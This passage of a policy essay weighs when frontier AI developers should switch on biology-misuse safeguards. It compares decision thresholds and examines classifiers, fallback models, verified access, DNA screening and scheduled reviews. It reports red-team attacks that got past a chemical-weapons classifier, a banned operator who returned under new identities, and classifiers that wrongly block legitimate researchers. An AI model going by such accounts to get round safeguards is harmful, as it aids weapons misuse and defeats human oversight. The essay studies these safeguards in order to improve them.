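A developer that is about to publish a model's weights has more reason to wait than C/B suggests, because it can't act on what it learns later. Suppose p is 4%, below the threshold of 5.9%, and the published copies would matter for three years. Releasing the weights now costs 4% × $8.5 billion × 3 = $1,020 million on average. If withholding the weights costs $500 million a year, holding them back for an eight-month trial and then acting on the result costs about $380 million on average. If the model were closed and the figures were the same, the developer would do best to release it without the safeguards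 while it runs the trial.

### How other standards would decide

Developers don't use the C/B rule. The table shows where their standards and the alternatives differ from it, assuming that the probability is 8% and B is the survey's $8.5 billion. The columns are the four cases from before.

| | $500 million, no substitutes | $500 million, with substitutes | $3 billion, no substitutes | $3 billion, with substitutes |
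|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/B rule | On | Off | Off | Off |
| C/B rule, but ignoring substitutes | On | On | Off | Off |
| "Cannot rule out", if below 1% counts as ruled out | On | On | On | On |
| Miss at most 5% of dangerous models | On | On | On | On |
| Act only above 10% | Off | Off | Off | Off |

Anthropic and OpenAI switched safeguards on because they couldn't rule the capability out. Neither has published a probability at which it would count as ruled out, so the 1% is an assumption. If the survey's B is right, a developer that acts at 1% behaves as if its safeguards cost less than $85 million a year. With Righetti's B, that limit rises to about $520 million. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the safeguards are cheap and the danger is large. It is a bad guide to choosing between a narrow classifier and a filter that blocks almost all of biology, because its result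 is the same for both.

Another approach is for the developer to promise to miss no more than 5% of dangerous models. Suppose 100 of 2,000 models are dangerous, and the developer puts safeguards on every model that reaches a test threshold. If the threshold is low enough that 95 of the dangerous models and 57% of the harmless ones reach it, the developer keeps its promise but also puts safeguards on 1,083 harmless models. Only 8% of the models with safeguards are dangerous. The promise doesn't limit false triggers, and a developer can always keep it by putting safeguards on every model.

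Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a form of trigger that several companies could share. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates in thousands of simulated scenarios. The trigger would fire if, at the 90th percentile of the scenarios, the model multiplied the overall chance of success by more than a set amount, such as two. This means it would fire when there is more than a 10% chance that the model helps that much, which is the last row of the table. With the survey's B, a fixed 10% is right only if the safeguards cost about $850 million a year. However, a fixed figure is easier to audit than a calculation that each company does for itself, and Anterola and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

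The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose also wouldn't fire on better planning alone. It would fire only if the help reached the stages where physical work or hands-on skill now stops people, such as obtaining materials and preparing the agent. But nobody has published the estimates for those stages, so they describe the trigger as a target for future work, not something a company could apply today.

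Regulators in other industries often limit the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power in Britain, where the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A similar pair of limits could work well with the C/B rule. A developer would always act above the upper limit, would not have to act below the lower one, and would weigh costs against benefits in between. The upper limit would prevent the developer from using a high estimate of C to excuse a very large danger.

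Counting only the risk that a model adds to existing tools is already part of the C/B rule, because B should leave out harm that people could do without the model. In the second row of the table, a developer forgets this and turns safeguards on at 8%, although substitutes have raised the threshold to 24%.

Counting only the risk that a developer's own model adds has a serious flaw when several developers do it at once. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, safeguards would cost each company $250 million a year, and an attacker can use either model. Neither company can prevent any harm by acting alone, so each correctly concludes that its own model adds no risk. If both acted, they would spend $500 million a year and, if the danger is real, prevent $8.5 billion in harm a year. At a probability of 8%, the expected benefit is $680 million a year, so both should act, but neither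 will if it counts only added risk. A company that uses this method should therefore also consider what would happen if its competitors made the same choice.

### Invented numbers

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows B or p. Anterola and colleagues point out that researchers can check an estimate for cyberattacks against breach reports and databases of software flaws. For biological attacks by novices, they argue, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the death toll is hypothetical, so no later event can show that an estimate was wrong. They give a figure for cyberattacks but decline to give one for biology.

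They are right that these numbers are opinions. But they want a threshold that outsiders can audit and perhaps one day enforce, and that requires firmer evidence than a developer needs for a choice it has to make anyway. A developer that refuses to calculate still has to turn safeguards on or leave them off, and either choice implies a judgment about whether C/B is above or below p. Writing the numbers down lets others see which ones the decision depends on.

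Break-even probabilities can also show when the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If safeguards cost $500 million and prevent half of the yearly deaths, Righetti's 90% range for those deaths puts the break-even probability between 0.04% and about 10%. Anyone who puts the probability above 10% should therefore want these safeguards wherever in that range the true number of deaths falls, at least if there are no substitutes. For safeguards that cost $3 billion, the break-even probability could be as high as 57%, so the decision depends on numbers nobody has. Anterola and colleagues treat their cyber estimate the same way, making strong claims only where the conclusion holds across a tenfold range of damage figures.

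Writing a calculation out can also expose a mistake in its structure. If an attacker has three independent ways to obtain a material, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Treating them as a single step with a 10% chance gives little more than a third of the correct risk.

A more worrying problem is that the people doing the calculation may want a particular answer. Raising C from $500 million to $3 billion moves the threshold from 5.9% to 35%, and a company under pressure could find arguments for either figure. Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict limit on risk would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend that companies consider risk estimates without letting them determine decisions, and rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to check. The C/B rule fits this advice best if a developer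 uses it to decide in advance how much evidence it needs to switch the safeguards on, and not to argue about a model it is about to release.

*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a post by an anonymous biologist, favors putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology and deciding from data instead of imagined catastrophes. The post is mainly about government regulation, where a mistake is harder to undo. For a company's own safeguards, a burden of proof is a high threshold for acting. If danger must be more likely than not, a developer who puts its probability at 49% would accept an expected loss of almost $4.2 billion a year to save $500 million. But if safeguards cost $3 billion and substitutes remove most of the protection, the biologist's conclusion is correct regardless of who has the burden of proof.

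### Losses so large that they decide everything

Suppose someone adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance that a novice's weapon kills all eight billion people. Nobody could ever check that estimate, but it implies 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, a year. If safeguards would prevent those deaths, the threshold for the cheaper safeguards falls from 5.9% to 0.6%.

One reply is that the imagined disaster may not belong in this decision. A disease that could kill everyone would probably have to be new, so it belongs under CB-2, and a developer that also counts it here is counting it twice.

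Repeating the calculation without the worst cases also helps. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths could cut Righetti's B to about a quarter of its value, which would raise the threshold for the cheaper safeguards from 1% to 4%. A developer that puts the probability at 8% would act either way, so it doesn't need to settle the argument about extreme cases. One that puts it at 2% would act only because of those cases, and should say so openly.

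If B includes a remote chance of catastrophe, C should include a remote chance of losing a large benefit, such as the millions of lives that the biologist hopes to save. Nobody has shown that safeguards delay such benefits, but even a small delay could outweigh the deaths they prevent. If frontier models would save 50,000 people a year and safeguards slowed this work by 2%, an extra 1,000 people would die each year, compared with the 850 that safeguards save in the illustrative case. Even the $3 billion figure for C corresponds to only 300 lives, fewer than would be lost if a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year came out four months late.

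### Who pays and who benefits

The rule adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. Biologists and their future patients bear most of C, while everyone who might catch the disease shares the protection. The total can look good even when a few people bear nearly all the losses and never agreed to them. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on risk mostly reflects concern for total welfare, and that other principles, such as fairness or consent, can lead to different limits. For instance, oil and gas facilities in the United States have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

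A decision-maker can allow for this by giving some people's losses more weight. If the burden on researchers counts double, the threshold in the cheapest case rises from 5.9% to 12%. Reducing the burden itself is usually better. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends trusted access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight to make up for the looser restrictions on the model. If this removed four fifths of a $3 billion burden without weakening the protection, the threshold would fall from 35% to 7%, and most of the benefit would go to the people who bore the largest losses.

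The developer decides when to act but bears only part of the harm from either error. Suppose that safeguards would cost it $100 million a year in lost customers, and that it would have to pay for 1% of the harm from an attack, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Its private B is then $85 million, less than the safeguards would cost, so it will never act voluntarily, even though everyone else would want it to act at 5.9%. If blocked biologists have nowhere else to go and it loses only $2 million, its private threshold is 2.4%, and it will act too soon. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators are biased too, because people will blame them for an epidemic but hardly ever for a delayed cure.

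## Choosing and revising safeguards so that a false alarm costs less

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on which safeguards the developer turns on in response. The table lists the main options, from least to most burdensome for legitimate users.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What legitimate users lose if the trigger was false |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with action against accounts | People who need help for weeks and leave a trail | Some privacy, and in a few cases an account closed by mistake |
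| A narrow classifier | Requests for help with known weapons | Answers to questions close to the forbidden ones |
| A wider classifier with fallback | Requests that are dangerous only if the strongest model answers | The difference between the two models, over more subjects |
| A block on a whole topic | Dangerous uses that the developer can't yet recognise | The best model, for a whole field |
| Restricted release | All of these, and dangers in other fields | The model itself, for everyone the developer hasn't selected |

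A developer that is unsure whether its model would help novices build weapons could begin with the lighter safeguards and add heavier ones if evidence of the risk grows. Whether that is safe depends on how much help an attacker needs and how fast the developer can react.

### Safeguards against people who need a lot of help

The protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 assume a non-expert attacker, who would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, according to the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A safeguard against such a person doesn't have to catch every request.

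Staff could review an account only after a monitoring system has flagged three of its requests. If the system flags just 20% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones, staff would review 96% of attackers who send 30 dangerous requests and 0.3% of users who send 30 harmless ones. A classifier with the same accuracy that blocked requests one at a time would let 80% of the dangerous ones through. The calculation assumes that each flag is independent, so it probably underestimates both missed attackers and false alarms, because an attacker with a good jailbreak may never set off a flag and a virologist's ordinary work may set off flags every day.

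Anthropic therefore also uses classifiers that block requests in real time, and it invited outsiders to attack an early version by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifier on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. Their answers also usually had less detail than an unguarded model would have given. Anthropic later deployed smaller classifiers with a lower target for wrongly blocking legitimate users, even though it acknowledged that these might be easier to defeat.

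Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness in one to ten days. If an attacker needs months of advice, a developer can reasonably start with a narrow classifier, because it can widen the classifier before the attacker finishes. This reasoning doesn't hold for anyone who needs only a few answers, and Anthropic says its protection is weaker against such people. A skilled biologist stuck on one difficult step is more likely than a novice to need only a few answers.

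### What a fallback costs

A fallback sends a blocked request to a second model, so a user blocked by mistake loses only the difference in ability between the two models. An attacker loses the same amount, so a fallback protects people only if the second model is much worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour protein-design test and that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 82.6%. If an unguarded Opus 5.5 answered the blocked requests, neither biologists nor attackers would lose much. Anthropic sends those requests to the older Opus 5 instead.

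The same page has a rare measurement of how much the filter hinders scientific work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, and on a set of scientific research tasks they scored 74.6% and 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is due to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. It is very small, but it is an average over many kinds of research, and Anthropic lists no Fable score for protein design, the kind of work the filter diverts.

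Small details of how a fallback works can add to the burden of a false alarm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block with words they never typed. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. If a wrongful block comes at the fifth of 40 messages and the user does nothing, the weaker model answers 36 of them, though only one block has occurred.

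Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has produced anything, and then charges separately for the answer from Opus. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. The company says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. On the same page, it warns that Fable diverts a large share of questions in fields such as drug design. Both statements can be true if Anthropic counts a diverted question from a drug designer as a correct block, even though the drug designer has been wrongly blocked and pays the charge. Refunding accounts that show no other sign of an attack would be an easy way to make a false alarm cheaper.

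### The August 2026 revision

Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's launch filter shows how much a developer can reduce wrongful blocks without changing its assessment of the model. The filter is a classifier that learns from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Over several weeks, the company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends).

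The 85% cut in biology fallbacks most helped doctors, nurses and people who wanted to understand a symptom, a laboratory result or a biology lesson. Researchers in fields that the filter still diverts, such as toxicology, gained much less. Toxicology is hard to sort, as Anthropic's example of captopril shows. Scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

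Even the revised filter blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. A classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests, and attackers try to make dangerous requests look ordinary. Blocking requests that fall just on the harmless side catches some dangerous ones that the classifier would otherwise misjudge.

Widening a safety margin further can block many more harmless requests for each extra malicious one it catches. For example, a classifier might catch 95% of malicious requests and block 1% of harmless ones, but with a wider margin catch 99% and block 10%. In a million biology requests, ten of them malicious, the wider margin would catch 0.4 more malicious requests on average and block 90,000 more harmless ones, or 225,000 wrongful blocks for each extra catch. If retraining produced a classifier that caught 99%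 while blocking only 2%, the developer would keep the protection of the wider margin with a fifth of its wrongful blocks.

Anthropic says its revision was an improvement of this second kind, because the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. But its announcement doesn't give the rate of missed dangerous requests, and that rate can't be worked out from the 85% reduction. If the launch filter had diverted a million requests, ten of them malicious, the revised one would divert 150,000, which might include all ten malicious requests or only three. Anthropic presumably measured the miss rate when it checked the new classifier. Publishing an overall rate would let outsiders judge the revision without telling an attacker which wording gets through.

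### Who gets looser safeguards

The filter still diverts the researchers who most need the strongest model, so Anthropic offers some of them verified access. An early version, in place in May 2025, fully exempted some customers with a legitimate business need from the real-time classifiers. Staff first checked by hand that each organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. The company recognised that an attacker might exploit an exemption, and paid outside firms to look for stolen login credentials from exempt organisations.

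The Life Sciences Verification Program has replaced this all-or-nothing exemption with what Anthropic describes as a more permissive set of safeguards for biology on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The program is meant for life-science professionals. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes access as open to vetted individuals and organisations, while Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted organisations.

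Amateurs, most students and people between jobs will find it hard to show that they are professionals. Researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services can't use the programme. Anthropic also retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which may rule out a hospital or drug company that has promised not to share its data. Anthropic lets some cybersecurity customers keep an existing exemption from retention until it can run the monitoring on customers' own storage. No programme helps someone who is first blocked on the day of an outbreak, unless their employer applied beforehand.

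Anthropic's cybersecurity programme has more detailed terms, which would be worth copying. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting software flaws, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test. A review may take weeks, individuals can't apply, and organisations that qualify get Defense Access while they wait.
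- Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Two of these ideas would make a false alarm in biology much less harmful. An independent biologist could qualify through published work instead of an employer, and applicants could get partly loosened safeguards during a long review. A third idea comes from Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists, in which the head of an academic laboratory applies once and then adds the rest of the group. If verified access worked the same way, a laboratory of 20 people would need one application instead of 20, but a careless laboratory head could let in the wrong person. OpenAI has a comparable programme for cybersecurity, Trusted Access for Cyber, and Liu has also enrolled in it.

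### What content and identity can't show

Both classifiers and verification depend on recognising dangerous work or dangerous people, which can be hard even after a detailed investigation. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reported that Anthropic investigated in depth each of the five biology cases for which it banned users in 2026, and still could not determine whether the researchers meant to cause harm.

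Experts disagree about the content of the five cases. One involved a grant application to find mutations that make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread better or escape the immune system. Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park*, part of a weekly series on risky virology, argues that the only reason to do such work today is to threaten or do harm. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many or all of the experiments in the five cases were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He said researchers often put mutations seen in nature into a suitable virus, or a stand-in for one, to learn what they do. Both men judged from a summary that withheld important details. But if specialists disagree this much about a whole project, a classifier that sees one request at a time can't be expected to settle the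 question.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how differently the safeguards treated the five cases. The classifier blocked the chikungunya requests. A bird flu researcher could get answers only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models, so Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. The safeguards let Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, because the plan was to weaken the virus. Two projects on toxins went ahead almost unhindered. Anthropic says this was by design, since that classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were trained scientists working on new compounds.

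Identity was no easier to judge, because the account holders had hidden where they were, and one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. Working scientists, some at credible institutions, were using the accounts, and they would have passed a check of their qualifications. Even an honest applicant may not know what the work is for. Thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An institution's nationality is therefore a poor sign that a particular project is dangerous.

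Closing accounts had limited success as well. The operator behind the chikungunya case ran a platform for dozens of life scientists, returned within days of the ban, and soon used new identities. It then sent other companies' more permissive models biology questions that Claude would refuse. Monitoring still helped, because the investigation that followed the blocked request uncovered the whole platform, which the classifier couldn't have done alone.

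Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support its premise that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in technical work. They are weaker support for trusted-user programmes, because the people involved were skilled at posing as someone else and might have had a credible laboratory to show.

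Verification is easier for a novice trigger, though. A developer only needs to confirm that a virologist is trained, not that their intentions are good, because the rule isn't about experienced professionals. If novices were a developer's only concern, it could loosen the safeguards for anyone who proved several years of laboratory work, without asking about each project. A university email address wouldn't be enough, since the level of training CB-1 describes is an undergraduate degree in science. The heavier checks in current programmes make sense mainly as protection against experts, so their burden shouldn't count against the novice trigger.

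### Screening DNA orders instead

Some critics of model safeguards, such as Dean Ball, would rather guard the physical steps of making a weapon. The main proposal is to require companies that make synthetic DNA to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and to check who is buying. This would protect against the attack that Active Site's trial imitated, making a virus from its known genetic sequence, because a novice would have to get the DNA from somewhere.

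A false alarm about novices does much less harm under this proposal. The screening doesn't affect a student who asks about mitochondria, or a doctor or vaccine researcher who isn't ordering DNA. If novices couldn't have done the bench work, the screening still protects against people who could. It also works when someone uses an open-weight model or a chatbot whose developer has no safeguards.

The proposal also doesn't depend on novices lacking hands-on skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One person's success at chemistry doesn't show how many people would fail at virology, and the wet-lab trials are better evidence on that.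 But a government can require suppliers to check their orders, and it can't keep hands-on skill scarce by law.

Screening leaves several gaps:

- It does nothing about chemical weapons, which CB-1 also covers.
- It can't stop people who already have a dangerous organism. Anthropic thought that the bird-flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.
- Suppliers may fail to recognise a redesigned sequence. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* describes Microsoft research in which toxins redesigned with AI got past commercial screening software until the makers patched it.
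- It works poorly if customers can go to a supplier that doesn't screen.
- A respectable laboratory with bad intentions may pass the check on who is buying.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, argues that the five cases expose gaps in DNA screening, in US rules on risky research, and in rules on AI. If governments closed the screening gap, an AI developer's safeguards wouldn't have to be as strict. The developer can say in advance that it will narrow its biology filter once the law requires DNA suppliers to screen.

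### Why developers seldom withdraw a trigger

Developers revise filters much more readily than the judgments behind them. Evidence about a model usually arrives after its users have moved on to newer ones, as it did with the trial that included Opus 4. Even a correct finding that Opus 4 had been harmless in novices' hands would have helped biologists little, because they were already using its successors. The original judgment carries over to those models, so the safeguards continue even if the first alarm was false.

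The reason for the safeguards may also have changed, from the risk of helping novices to the risk of helping sophisticated users. Anthropic now says its tests clearly showed that Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can't say the same of today's models, so most of the blocks on Fable would remain even if a trial showed that those models don't help novices.

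Staff also have an incentive to leave safeguards in place. People will blame them if they remove a safeguard and an attack follows, but nobody adds up the thousands of hours lost to an unnecessary one. A developer can reduce this problem by leaving the classifier running without letting it block anything. The classifier would still record what it would have blocked, and the developer could switch blocking back on the same day. Withdrawing a trigger would then be a much smaller step than dismantling the safeguards.

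### A review with a date

Reviewing whether the current model needs its safeguards is more useful than arguing about the model that triggered them. Because incentives discourage reopening the question, the developer should commit to a review procedure when it turns the safeguards on.

Anthropic should begin by publishing how often its safeguards block people at each level of access. The cybersecurity programme offers a partial model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 through ten simulated attacks, five times each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These figures show what each level permits, but not how often the safeguards interrupt ordinary defensive work, because every task in the test was an attack.

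A biology version would need routine research tasks as well as dangerous ones, and the developer should publish the results for both. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of dangerous requests, the developer would have to test it on about 300 varied dangerous requests without a single miss. The developer could also ask outside biologists to grade 100 real blocked requests each month, with users' consent. If they judged 70 of the 100 harmless, the true share of blocked requests that are harmless would probably be between about 60% and 80%, which is precise enough to decide whether the rules need rewriting.

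The review also needs a date, such as six months after the trigger or the release of the next major model, whichever comes first. Anthropic's regular risk reports already include a section on changes to its safeguards since the last report, which could provide an occasion for the review. The developer must also decide what happens if the date passes without new evidence. A reasonable default is to let blocks on whole topics lapse but keep the narrow classifier and the monitoring, because automatically removing every safeguard would be reckless if the danger were real, and automatically renewing them all would make the date meaningless. To renew a broad block, the developer would have to publish a new reason.

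Naming the decisive evidence in advance makes it harder to explain an unwelcome result away. A developer might commit itself to something like this:

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| In a large trial with a current model, few novices finish and the model adds almost nothing | Stop blocking on account of novices; keep monitoring and leave the classifier on standby |
| The safeguards block many routine research tasks | Rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier, whatever happens to the trigger |
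| The law requires DNA suppliers in the main markets to screen orders | Narrow the filter for work that depends on ordered DNA |
| An open-weight model gives nearly the same dangerous help | Recalculate how much protection is left, and drop blocks that no longer justify their burden |
| Far more novices complete a connected series of steps with a model than without | Widen the filter and limit the strongest model to verified users |
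| A jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions becomes public | Widen the filter at once, until the repair is ready |

Acting on the last two findings shouldn't have to wait for the review date. A developer needs the freedom to tighten safeguards immediately, but if loosening them takes a year of argument, safeguards tightened after a false alarm will always stay in place too long. Emergency measures could expire after 60 days unless the reviewers confirm them.

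The developer's own staff know the most about the safeguards, but their company loses customers when safeguards are too strict and damages its reputation when they are too lax. Government officials could judge the safeguards instead, as they already help to do for the highest level of cybersecurity access, but a researcher in Nigeria might reasonably doubt that American officials would give much weight to a vaccine for Lassa fever. A small outside panel would probably do better if it included both biosecurity specialists and biologists who use the models every day, and if its members could see the harmless requests the classifier blocked as well as the dangerous ones it missed. The developer could keep the final decision, provided it published the panel's advice and explained any departure from it.
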